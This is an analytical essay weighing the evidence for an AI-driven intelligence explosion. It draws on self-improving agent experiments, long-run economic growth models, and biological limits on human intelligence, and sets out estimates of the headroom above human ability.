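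Cook and colleagues compared agents that learned over several short lifetimes, one generation after another, with agents that learned over a single lifetime of the same total length. Performance improved over the generations, and the multi-generation agents beat the single-lifetime agents on every task. Because total experience was equal, the advantage came from dividing the learning across generations. But the researchers chose which agent the next generation would observe, and the tasks have natural limits, since later generations have nothing to add once an agent knows the whole sequence of digits.

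Information can degrade when it is passed on without selection. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of small language models, each on text written by the one before. The models got worse at predicting real text, and rare material tended to disappear first. When the researchers kept 10 per cent of the original human text in each round, the loss was minor. When Jérémy Perez and colleagues had language models repeatedly rewrite stories and other texts, the texts drifted towards typical forms, more strongly when the instructions left the models more freedom.

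Later experiments added selection. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite its own program, tested each new version and kept an archive of versions that later ones could build on. The underlying language model stayed the same, so any accumulated improvement was in the surrounding code. The system did worse when it had no archive or could not improve how it modified itself. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Zhaotian Weng and colleagues (2026) let groups of such agents share their experience instead of evolving in separate lines. This is closer to culture, because an agent could use discoveries made outside its own line.

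| Experiment | Measure | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Perplexity on real text (lower is better) | 20, first model | 28, after several generations |
| Zhang and colleagues | SWE-bench coding tasks solved | 20%, starting agent | 50% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Polyglot coding tasks solved | 14%, starting agent | 31% |
| Weng and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved | 57%, earlier self-improving method | 71% |
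| Weng and colleagues | Polyglot coding tasks solved | 68%, earlier self-improving method | 88% |

The large coding gains support the view that AI systems can build on one another's discoveries. But on SWE-bench Verified, sharing only brought Weng's agents roughly level with the best agents designed by people, which already solved about 72 per cent of the tasks.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, went beyond existing human knowledge. It keeps a population of programs, uses language models to propose changes, and selects among the results with an automatic test. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also improved on the best known solution to about a fifth of the more than 50 mathematical problems it was tried on. No text it could have learned from contained these discoveries, which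 counts against treating language models purely as a way to retrieve what people know.

None of these experiments shows the open-ended improvement seen in human culture. In each one, people chose the task and supplied the score, and the coding agents could not score above 100 per cent. AlphaEvolve comes closest because mathematics will not run out of problems, but people still had to pose each problem in a form that a program could grade. To demonstrate open-ended improvement convincingly, agents would have to find worthwhile problems themselves, judge their answers where no automatic test exists, and still be improving after many generations.

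## What past accelerations of economic growth suggest

Experiments on AI systems that build on one another's discoveries cover a very short time. Human societies have built on earlier discoveries for much longer, and estimates of world population and output give a rough record of the results. Growth has sped up a great deal in that time, and several economists have asked whether it will speed up again. Their work is more relevant to how fast change could come than to whether human-level AI is possible or how capable AI could become.

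### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson had worked out the numbers behind his side of the 2008 debate ten years earlier, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998). He proposed that the world economy has passed through a few growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time. He used estimates of world output that DeLong (1998) had derived largely from population figures, but replaced the oldest ones with newer estimates. The table gives the results from his May 2000 revision.

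| Growth mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 550 million years ago | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 4900 BC | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 times |

When Hanson wrote, world output was doubling about every 15 years, much slower than the 6.3 years he estimated for industry. The difference comes from the formula he used to combine an old mode x with a new mode y, (xᶜ + yᶜ)^(1/c), in which a large c makes the switch sudden and a c near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting c was 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour, and 0.094 for the switch to industry. On this fit, the world is still moving from farming's growth rate to industry's, and reached the halfway point only in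 2020.

Hanson extrapolated by assuming that the next growth mode will shorten the economy's doubling time by about the same factor as past ones did. Industry's doubling time is about 2,300 days. Dividing that by the past factors of 152, 246 and 144 gives 15, 9 and 16 days, so the next economy would double every week or two.

The method is less reliable than the agreement between these three answers suggests. When Hanson simply added the modes together, he needed four modes after the animal-brain mode, two of which began after 1700. His estimates of the next doubling time then ranged from two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, had given a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, the abstract of Hanson (2000), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described the doubling time as "measured in days", though it claimed only that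 history "weakly suggests" this.

The date of the next transition is even less certain. If industry had multiplied output by as much as foraging or farming did before being replaced, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, dates that Hanson noted had already passed. When he counted growth slightly differently, he got 2067 and 2075, or 2120 with brains as the comparison.

The fitted curve implies that output would grow about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but output only doubled. Part of the gap is because DeLong had added an allowance for better and more varied goods, which quadrupled growth between 1800 and 2000. With the same allowance, the actual increase is about 2.3-fold, still short of the curve. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the formula underestimated growth over the twentieth century, giving a 22-fold increase when the actual figure was 37-fold.

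### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Hanson suggested that a new mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, but his curves don't depend on any particular cause. The economist Michael Kremer built his model around one. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. More people therefore means more inventors, and everyone can use what each of them invents. The model has four steps:

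1. Land is fixed, so output is Y = A × pᵃ, where A is the level of technology, p is population and a is less than 1. Adding people lowers output per person.
2. Population grows until output per person falls to subsistence. A 1 per cent improvement in technology therefore supports 1/(1 − a) per cent more people, which is 3 per cent if a is two-thirds.
3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology grows at the rate g × p, where g is research productivity per person.
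4. Population therefore grows at the rate g × p/(1 − a).

In Kremer's model, doubling the population doubles the growth rate, which would stay constant in exponential growth. Each doubling therefore takes half as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time and population reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind and, presumably as a joke, gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026.

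Kremer found that over most of history, annual population growth in per cent was about 0.52 times the population in billions. At that rate, growing from one billion people to two should take 95 years, from two to four 48 years, and from four to eight 24 years. The actual times were roughly 110, 45 and 47 years. The rule worked well until the 1970s, but the next doubling took about twice as long as it predicted.

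It failed because people had fewer children as they became richer. Kremer allowed for this in a fuller version of his model, in which population can grow only so fast. Technology eventually outpaces it, and income per person rises above subsistence. Past some level of income, the birth rate falls, and extra technology no longer produces extra inventors. If new ideas also get harder to find as technology advances, growth in technology depends on growth in the number of researchers and fades if that number stops rising.

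This is a good reason not to extend the population curve, but a weaker reason to rule out another acceleration, because AI could restore the feedback loop between economic growth and research. A richer economy can build more computers and run more AI researchers on them without waiting for the human population to grow.

Kremer's second test compares regions, so it doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. Rising seas separated several regions at the end of the last ice age, when all of them had similar technology. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have had more advanced technology than the others by the time Europeans reached those others. Henrich made a similar argument about tools in Tasmania.

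| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Kremer ranks the four regions' technology in the same order as their land area, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out. But the Old World also had more animals and plants that people could domesticate, and four regions are too few to separate the effect of that advantage from the effect of having more inventors. When Kremer set his equation to match the Old World, it gave the Americas a population density of 0.056 people per square kilometer, about a sixth of his estimate.

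### Roodman's fit

Kremer's model treats growth as exactly proportional to size, and it handles random shocks crudely. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, let the data choose the strength of the effect and built chance into the process itself, so that a plague or a lucky invention changes everything afterwards. In simplified form, his equation is

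growth rate = s × yᴮ + δ + random shocks,

where y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest, and δ allows for depreciation. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as output rises, and output reaches infinity in finite time.

For output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. If depreciation is ignored, this means that growth becomes about 46 per cent faster each time output doubles, so each doubling takes 68 per cent as long as the last. World output doubled in the 19 years to 2019. On this pattern, the next doubling would take 13 years and the one after that 9, and all doublings after 2019 would together take about 41 years. Growth on Roodman's fitted curve is higher than actual growth has recently been, so the curve reaches infinity sooner, in a median year of 2047.

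He doesn't believe that output will become infinite, and takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. In one simulation, he let economic activity use up natural resources, and output collapsed instead of exploding.

Roodman acknowledges that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was high compared with what the equation implied from earlier data, and that growth since 1960 has fallen further and further behind it. This shortfall has pushed the predicted explosion later. Using data only up to 2000, his preferred method gives a median explosion year of 2031, so 19 more years of data postponed the explosion by 16 years. A forecast that moves later almost as fast as time passes is poor evidence about the 2040s, although the long acceleration before 1960 still needs an explanation.

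### Ancient data and the choice of events

Nobody counted the world's population before modern times. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) describes the method behind all six datasets it considers as "educated guess-work". Estimates for dates before 10,000 BC are even less reliable. Hanson relied on just two. One is half a million people between 1 million and 500,000 BC, and Roodman found that it seems to contain an arithmetic error. Multiplying the source's land area by its population density gives 9.65 million, more than twice the usual estimate for 10,000 BC. The other, about 10,000 people 2 million years ago, comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which modern people descend, and many more people may have been alive at the time.

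Errors of this size matter less than one might expect. If 100,000 people were alive 2 million years ago, the foraging population would have doubled about every 370,000 years instead of every 224,000, and the jump to farming would have been larger than Hanson thought. When Roodman changed his ancient figures by up to a factor of e (about 2.7) in each direction, the explosion year stayed between 2043 and 2050. Growth is almost certainly faster now than in the Stone Age.

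Claims about the shape of the acceleration suffer more from poor data, because steady acceleration and a few sudden jumps can look much the same when observations are thousands of years apart. Radiocarbon dates give some independent evidence, and they don't fit neatly with Hanson's modes. TerraDaily's *New research shows same growth rate for farming non farming prehistoric people* reports that both farming and non-farming populations grew by about 0.04 per cent a year for thousands of years. At that rate a population doubles roughly every 1,700 years, over a hundred times faster than in Hanson's foraging mode. Foragers can't have kept this up for 2 million years, so their slow average probably combines long periods of growth with severe setbacks. If so, the foraging "mode" doesn't describe a steady growth rate, and the ratio of one mode's doubling time to the next mode's is less informative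 than it seems.

In his online post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel leans towards a similar view. If growth did not accelerate smoothly, he thinks the most likely alternative is that each era was messy and hard to describe, with a rough upper limit on how fast the economy could grow.

Anyone who extrapolates from past transitions also has to decide which events count. Hanson's table contains three speed-ups, and one of them starts from animal brains, which aren't a kind of output. Roodman notes that François Meyer, writing in 1947, instead picked upswings in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps between them shrink by about 60 per cent each time, which would put the next one around 2010. The breakthrough of deep learning in 2012 fits that date, but such a match is easy to find with this much freedom to choose the events.

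In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. He finds that it rises by roughly constant amounts rather than exponentially, with breaks in the trend around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report strong evidence for the same pattern across countries and periods. These findings undermine the assumption that an economy naturally settles into steady exponential growth between transitions, but they don't directly refute Hanson's curves, because productivity is only one component of output.

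### Reference classes or causes

Hanson's extrapolation assumes that the next transition will resemble the earlier ones, whereas Yudkowsky wanted a model of causes that would still hold once machines replaced human researchers. Moore's law shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months. If the engineers were programs running on those chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, but they would then think twice as fast and finish the second in nine. The third would take four and a half months, and the whole series would finish within three years. This is Kremer's loop with speed of thought in place of population. But the calculation assumes that faster chips require only thinking. If each new generation also requires a year to build a factory, no doubling can take less than a year, however fast the engineers think.

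Hanson hoped to catch errors like the missing factory by testing theories on familiar cases. His own estimates depended heavily on his choice of method. He had written a separate economic model in which machines replace most human labour, and in his summary it gave doubling times of "a year or so, or even much less", compared with a week or two from the growth modes.

Identifying a cause of the acceleration doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky either. Kremer and Roodman each propose one, but they measured its strength in human populations, which take 20 years to raise a new inventor. Roodman, commenting on Garfinkel's post, thinks it's easy to exaggerate the difference between modeling growth as a smooth acceleration and as a series of modes, since both are outside views. He cares more about whether a model specifies how random its errors should be. Without that, he says, any curve fits history,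 even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. He also points out that Hanson's modes can reach infinity in a finite time, as Roodman's own model does, if each mode is a hundred times faster than the last and arrives after a similar number of doublings.

Past accelerations of economic growth are a reason not to dismiss much faster growth merely because it would be unprecedented. But we can't infer from them whether AI will bring such growth, because that depends on which parts of research and production AI can speed up.

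### MacAskill and Moorhouse on research effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research labour. Their argument doesn't depend on counting transitions. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster. If human effort grows by 4 per cent a year, AI labour is growing about 21-fold every year.

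They base this on several trends. The computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, add perhaps another factor of three, according to an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. Together, these trends are equivalent to increasing training computation more than 30-fold a year. Developers also have more and more computers to run the finished models on.

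As long as AI does little useful research, its rapid growth hardly affects the total. If AI contributed 1 per cent as much as human researchers and its contribution grew 21-fold a year, it would match them in about a year and a half. A year after that, it would contribute 21 times as much as they do. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect the fastest progress in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

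Their estimate of effort is easier to defend than their inference from effort to progress. If the pace of progress is proportional to effort, a tenfold increase in pace takes ten times the effort. If the pace rises only with the square root of effort, the same increase takes a hundred times the effort, which would take about nine months longer to reach at 21-fold annual growth. Diminishing returns of this kind only delay the increase, as long as effort keeps growing that fast.

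Bottlenecks are a more serious problem. Suppose researchers spend 80 per cent of a project thinking and 20 per cent waiting for experiments. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only five times faster. To make it ten times faster, AI would also have to halve the waiting time, by choosing better experiments or replacing some with simulations. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu looked for a bottleneck in AI research, using data from four leading AI developers. In one version of their analysis, extra research labour could substitute for computing power, but it couldn't in a version that allowed for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models. The argument depends heavily on whether this substitution is possible, and there is little evidence either way.

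The findings about additive productivity growth are the best recent evidence against assuming that more research effort will produce faster progress, although they aren't about AI. The number of researchers rose greatly over the last century. If productivity still rose by about the same amount each year, either the extra researchers added little or discoveries became much harder to make. The philosopher David Thorstad raises similar doubts about the growth assumptions behind arguments for an intelligence explosion.

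Roodman's work suggests a partial reply. In one example of his model, output feeds back into people, skills, machines and technology, and growth can still accelerate even if research gets harder much faster than the rate he derives from United States data. The historical productivity figures may not reflect that feedback, because richer countries didn't produce more people. Whether AI would supply it depends on how quickly companies can turn higher output into more chips, power stations and laboratories.

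### Why output is not capability

An economy that doubled every two weeks would be 67 million times larger after a year. Hanson calculated that within six years of the new mode's first noticeable effect, output would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous 2 million years. He found it hard to see in detail how this could happen, and thought growth at close to these rates would reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

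Even if output did grow this fast for a while, we couldn't infer from that how capable AI had become. World output is the market value of goods and services, and it can rise because there are more workers rather than better ones. Much of the growth in Hanson's farming mode was of this kind. Between 10,000 BC and AD 1, in Roodman's data, income per person rose from about $400 to $467 a year while population rose from 4 million to 170 million. Output therefore grew about 50-fold, nearly all of it because there were more people. Similarly, a company that ran a million copies of a model instead of a thousand might produce far more even if the model couldn't do any new tasks.

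Capability can also rise with little effect on output. A system that proved a famous conjecture might add almost nothing to measured output for years, and one that did legal work almost free could reduce the market value of that work. A large gain in ability can also be hard to see in growth figures if it is rolled out gradually. One commenter on Garfinkel's post imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. At 1 per cent of output, a sector doubling every two years adds only about 0.4 percentage points to annual growth, which could be mistaken for an ordinary good year. It adds about 4 points once it reaches 10 per cent of output, but that takes more than six years at the same growth rate.

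## Whether biological limits leave room above human intelligence

Headroom is the distance between human cognitive ability and the best that is physically possible. We can investigate it more directly by asking why human intelligence stopped where it did than by studying records of economic growth, which can't show how large it is. Brains need food, they have to fit through a birth canal, and natural selection improves them only as long as cleverer people leave more descendants. If limits like these stopped human intelligence from rising, a machine without them might go much further.

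Yudkowsky thinks we can already see room for improvement above human intelligence. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and most fail a simple logic puzzle, the Wason selection task, on the first try. He also sees no reason why minds should suddenly become much harder to improve just above the human level. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes humans are close to the maximum, but we can't infer from poor mental arithmetic how much better a well-designed mind could be than a human scientist.

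### Energy and birth

An adult human brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. It makes up only 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about a fifth of its energy. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* compares the brain's share of the energy that a resting body uses:

| Group | Brain's share of resting energy use |
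|---|---|
| Most mammals | 3 to 4% |
| Monkeys and apes | about 8% |
| Human adults | 20 to 25% |
| Human five-year-olds | 44% |
| Human newborns | about 87% |

Larger brains make the energy problem worse. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* reports that, across mammals, a brain with 100 times the volume uses about 50 times the energy, while a body with 100 times the volume uses only 31 times as much.

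A data centre can draw 20 megawatts, enough to power a million human brains at 20 watts each. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 5 × 10¹³ per joule. Its *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that current chips perform about 10¹³ per joule. On these figures, the data centre performs only as many operations as about 200,000 brains.

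Estimates of how much more efficient chips could become than brains differ widely. The online essay *Brain efficiency* argues that brains are within roughly a factor of ten of the practical limit, which means that chips as efficient as brains could improve by at most about that much. Forethought's figures imply a gap of about 600,000 times, but they are based on the least energy needed to erase a bit and leave out the energy needed to move signals along wires. Even if the essay is right, developers can use more electricity than a brain does. They can therefore run more hardware, but whether this raises ability depends on the design and the training data.

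The limit that birth sets on brain size is less clear than it used to seem. In the traditional account, the obstetrical dilemma, babies with large brains need a wide birth canal but walking on two legs favours a narrow pelvis. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* finds that Neanderthal women's pelvises resembled modern women's in the regions that matter for birth but differed in those that matter for walking. It suggests that the main conflict was between childbirth and a stable pelvic floor. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* defends a wider version of the dilemma that includes pressures like this one. But *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique* reports that some other primates have an even tighter fit between the newborn's head and the pelvis.

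Human brains also do most of their growing after birth. According to *Take it to the limit*, a human newborn's brain is 28 per cent of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43 per cent in other primates. At 43 per cent, a mother with a 1,350 cubic centimetre brain would give birth to a baby with a brain of about 580 cubic centimetres, rather than 380. Researchers have not settled whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply explains the difference. Either way, natural selection could have produced larger adult brains by extending growth after birth, though children would have needed food and care for longer. A machine has no skull to limit its size, but this too only allows more hardware, which may not make the machine more intelligent.

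### Slow neurons, short lives and the target of selection

Neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, though billions of neurons can work at each step. Yudkowsky calculates that a single conversation lasting 150,000 years without a break, with one remark every five seconds, would contain about 10¹² remarks. A single 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day.

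Adding neurons can lengthen the delays in signals crossing the brain. *The Physical Limits to Genius*, in Scientific American, reports that signals take over 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

Removing this limit raises ability at some tasks, since computers routinely finish exact calculations that no person could. Language models have a similar limit. GPT-3 passed each piece of text through 96 layers, so it could do only a limited number of steps in sequence before producing the next piece. Reasoning models get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, and OpenAI reported in 2024 that its o1 model did better at competition mathematics when it reasoned for longer.

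Running the same mind faster produces the same thoughts sooner. Yudkowsky accepts that faster astronomers might spend more time waiting for telescopes. But most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, and he infers from this that thinking, rather than equipment, limits most research. This is good evidence that somewhat faster thinkers would speed up research, but weaker evidence about thinkers a thousand times faster, who would soon run out of idle equipment.

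A short life limits how much a brain can learn. Forethought suggests that brains are severely undertrained, by analogy with the finding that language models should be trained on about 20 pieces of text per parameter. By the same rule, a brain with about 10¹⁴ synapses would need 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data. A person who took in one piece a second would receive only about 10⁹ in 30 years and would need over 60 million years to receive them all.

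More data improves language models, but the analogy between them and the brain depends on what counts as a piece of data. By one common estimate, a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. If each bit counted, 30 years would supply about 10¹⁶ pieces of data, and the brain wouldn't be undertrained. Nobody has observed what a healthy brain would do with centuries of learning.

Finally, evolution selected brains for leaving descendants rather than for reasoning. Yudkowsky gives the example of John von Neumann, a mathematician widely considered one of the cleverest people of his time, who had one child. Developers can train a system directly on the task they care about, which raises its ability at that task. For example, chess programs far outplay people, whose brains evolved for other purposes. But training directly on a task doesn't guarantee the ability developers want, especially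 in fields where nobody can score the results reliably.

### Why brains stopped growing

The fossil record can also be read the opposite way. Brains may have stopped growing because extra brain no longer made people think better, in which case machines might meet the same obstacle. Human brains are certainly no larger than they were in the last ice age. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives a mean of 1,499 millilitres for 29 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic, the later part of that period. The modern average is about 1,350. Neanderthals also exceeded the modern average, with a mean of 1,415 overall and 1,567 for ten later ones, so whether they had larger brains than the *Homo sapiens* of the time depends on which Neanderthals we count.

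*Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decrease in human brain size over the last 10,000 years at about 10 per cent, and *Shrunken Social Brains?* reports that smaller bodies explain only part of it. Researchers disagree about when the decrease happened and whether it happened at all. In 2021 Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues dated it to about 3,000 years ago. Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the skull data the next year and found no decrease. They pointed out that more than half of the 987 skulls came from the last century, leaving few from the period when brains had supposedly shrunk.

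Even a real decrease wouldn't show that larger brains had stopped improving thought. Let C(n) be the cognitive ability that n neurons provide, and F(C) the fitness that this ability brings. Selection favours more neurons as long as

F′(C) × C′(n) > the fitness lost per neuron.

When growth stops, we know that the left side no longer exceeds the right, but not whether extra neurons stopped improving ability (C′ fell), extra ability stopped bringing more descendants (F′ fell), or the drawbacks of extra neurons grew. If brains did shrink, another possible reason is that they became more efficient.

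Yudkowsky illustrates diminishing fitness returns with a hunter who can already outwit every deer. The hunter gains little from becoming cleverer, even if a slightly larger brain would make him much cleverer. Such a limit wouldn't affect an AI developer. Yudkowsky illustrates diminishing cognitive returns with meals that each need a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, and so on, so nine meals take 54 units. If buns became free, 54 units would still produce only nine meals, because ten hot dogs take 55. Similarly, improving one part of a mind, including an AI's, may achieve little if another part is the bottleneck.

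Yudkowsky uses the Neanderthals to argue that human head size has not reached a hard limit set by birth, so selection for larger brains must have been weak in recent times. This undermines one popular argument for room above human intelligence, that birth stopped human brains from evolving to be larger. It leaves open the possibility that more intelligent people no longer had more children than others.

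### Whether humans crossed the last threshold of generality

In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), characters appeal to a "General Intelligence Theorem", according to which any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. They live among very fast computers, but nobody is superintelligent. The physicist David Deutsch similarly argues that people can in principle explain anything that can be explained.

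The idea resembles the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step calculation if it has enough time and memory. A person with unlimited paper and time could follow the same steps as that computer, and so could work through any program that an AI runs.

Yudkowsky replies that working through a program is different from understanding it. Someone who can't grasp linear algebra could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain by hand, but still wouldn't understand linear algebra, because the understanding would be in the simulation on paper. Simulating one second of von Neumann's thought at one operation a second would take about 30 million years, by Forethought's figure for the brain's computing speed. An immortal mouse might also be universal in the sense that it could work through any program given enough time. The Church-Turing thesis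 therefore sets no useful limit on how much better one mind can be than another at solving problems in a reasonable time.

Yudkowsky thinks that if there is a real threshold of generality, it lies above humans, at a mind that can quickly give itself a suitable way to represent almost any solvable problem. He concedes that people seem able to understand every future technology they can imagine. This is weak evidence that nothing lies beyond human understanding, because people are unlikely to imagine a technology they couldn't understand.

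Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, gives a different argument for a ceiling, concluding that no naturally evolved being anywhere will be smarter than humans. The biologist John Maynard Smith listed eight major transitions in evolution, including the origins of complex cells and of sexual reproduction, and the last was human language. Miles argues that language let people form groups far larger than family bands, and that because culture rather than genes held these groups together, natural selection no longer favoured greater intelligence.

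A list of past transitions can't show that there will never be another. Brains also seem to have kept growing long after culture began to accumulate, since complex toolmaking took off around 600,000 years ago and the last phase of brain growth in Gingerich's analysis ended only about 10,000 years ago. And if Miles is right, the ceiling exists because selection stopped, not because better minds are impossible, which would support the view that machines have room to exceed human intelligence.

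### Vinding on chimpanzees, humans and AI

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding disputes the common forecast that advanced AI will compare to humans as humans compare to chimpanzees. Humans have symbolic language and technology that improves over generations, while chimpanzees have neither. Vinding argues that this was a step from zero to one, which can't be repeated, and that later improvements can only extend what already exists. Similarly, predicting planetary orbits more accurately would be a small gain compared with going from no physics to modern physics. He also notes that most of the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans opened through culture, between early humans and people today, which connects his objection to the claim that culture was a one-time gain.

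Vinding also denies that AI would be as incomprehensible to us as science is to chimpanzees, since people can already calculate how much computing a machine could do if it captured all of a star's light. This is a real difference between us and chimpanzees, but people can know a system's limits without knowing what it will do, just as they can learn the rules of chess without being able to predict a chess program's next move.

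He also argues against a scale that puts a fool and Einstein close together and AI far beyond both. His example is chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game between them. A beginner has a rating of about 300, and the highest rating a human has reached is 2,882. Estimates for perfect play are around 3,600. The range among humans is therefore more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play.

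Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, so a rating gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If the best human has a strength of 1, a beginner has almost 0 and a perfect player has about 62. This changes the comparison, because nearly all the range between a beginner and a perfect player is above the best human on this scale.

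Neither scale is the correct one, so we can't tell from chess alone whether the human range is wide or narrow. The estimate for perfect play is also doubtful, because the best programs have ratings of around 3,600 on some computer lists, though these aren't strictly comparable with human ratings. Vinding's historical point is more secure. Computers took about four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a human novice to beating the world champion, so at least in chess they did not pass through the human range quickly.

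### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but rejects the claim that self-improving systems will keep accelerating until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks claims of such unusual growth need especially strong evidence.

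He is doubtful mainly because good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove this problem, because the easy discoveries would already have been made. He adds that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and that engineers run into physical limits, as with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

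Thorstad also examines Chalmers's claim that increasing intelligence increases the ability to design intelligent systems at least proportionately. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, whose fairly small advantage in talent over an average person led to the computer. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the start of a field, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but designed no computers, so intelligence and design ability aren't the same thing.

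Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it hard to believe that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But Ord's point about chess ratings applies here too, because a steady gain in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. This weakens Thorstad's argument but doesn't help his opponents much, because they can't claim that intelligence grows exponentially without justifying a scale for it.

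The argument about ideas is stronger, but it still allows acceleration for a while. In Forethought's model, AI systems take over research on AI software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Each doubling of total research effort doubles the quality of software r times, and progress speeds up only while r is above 1. The median starting value of r is 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. At the median, r reaches 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, and progress slows down from then on. The acceleration would be temporary, while Thorstad's argument is against sustained acceleration. In a separate note, Forethought considers whether shortages of training data would prevent acceleration and doubts that they would.

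Ord adds a reason to expect any acceleration to end early. For capability to approach infinity in a finite time, the rounds of improvement must keep getting shorter, with their length approaching zero. Some rounds depend on training a new model or building new chipmaking equipment, which take months or decades, and he doubts that anyone can shorten them indefinitely. Once they reach their minimum length, growth could still be very fast, but it would become roughly exponential.

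Thorstad's objections mainly concern how fast AI could improve. He calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would still grow a thousandfold in 20 years, without the growth rate increasing. His objections would also imply a limit on how far AI could improve if algorithms were already close to the best achievable, but he raises this only as a possibility.

### Estimates of the headroom

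Forethought has tried to quantify how far learning could improve beyond the human brain. It estimates that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years of learning, then considers seven ways to learn more from the same amount of computation.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
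| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best human genetic variants, and going further | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures together gives about 7,000, or 4 orders of magnitude, and the high figures give 14 orders. Forethought thinks the upper figure is extremely high and suspects some double counting, so it narrows the range to 4–10 orders. It expects the first AI able to automate AI research to learn 2–6 orders of magnitude less efficiently than a human. Adding that gap brings the total room for improvement to 6–16 orders.

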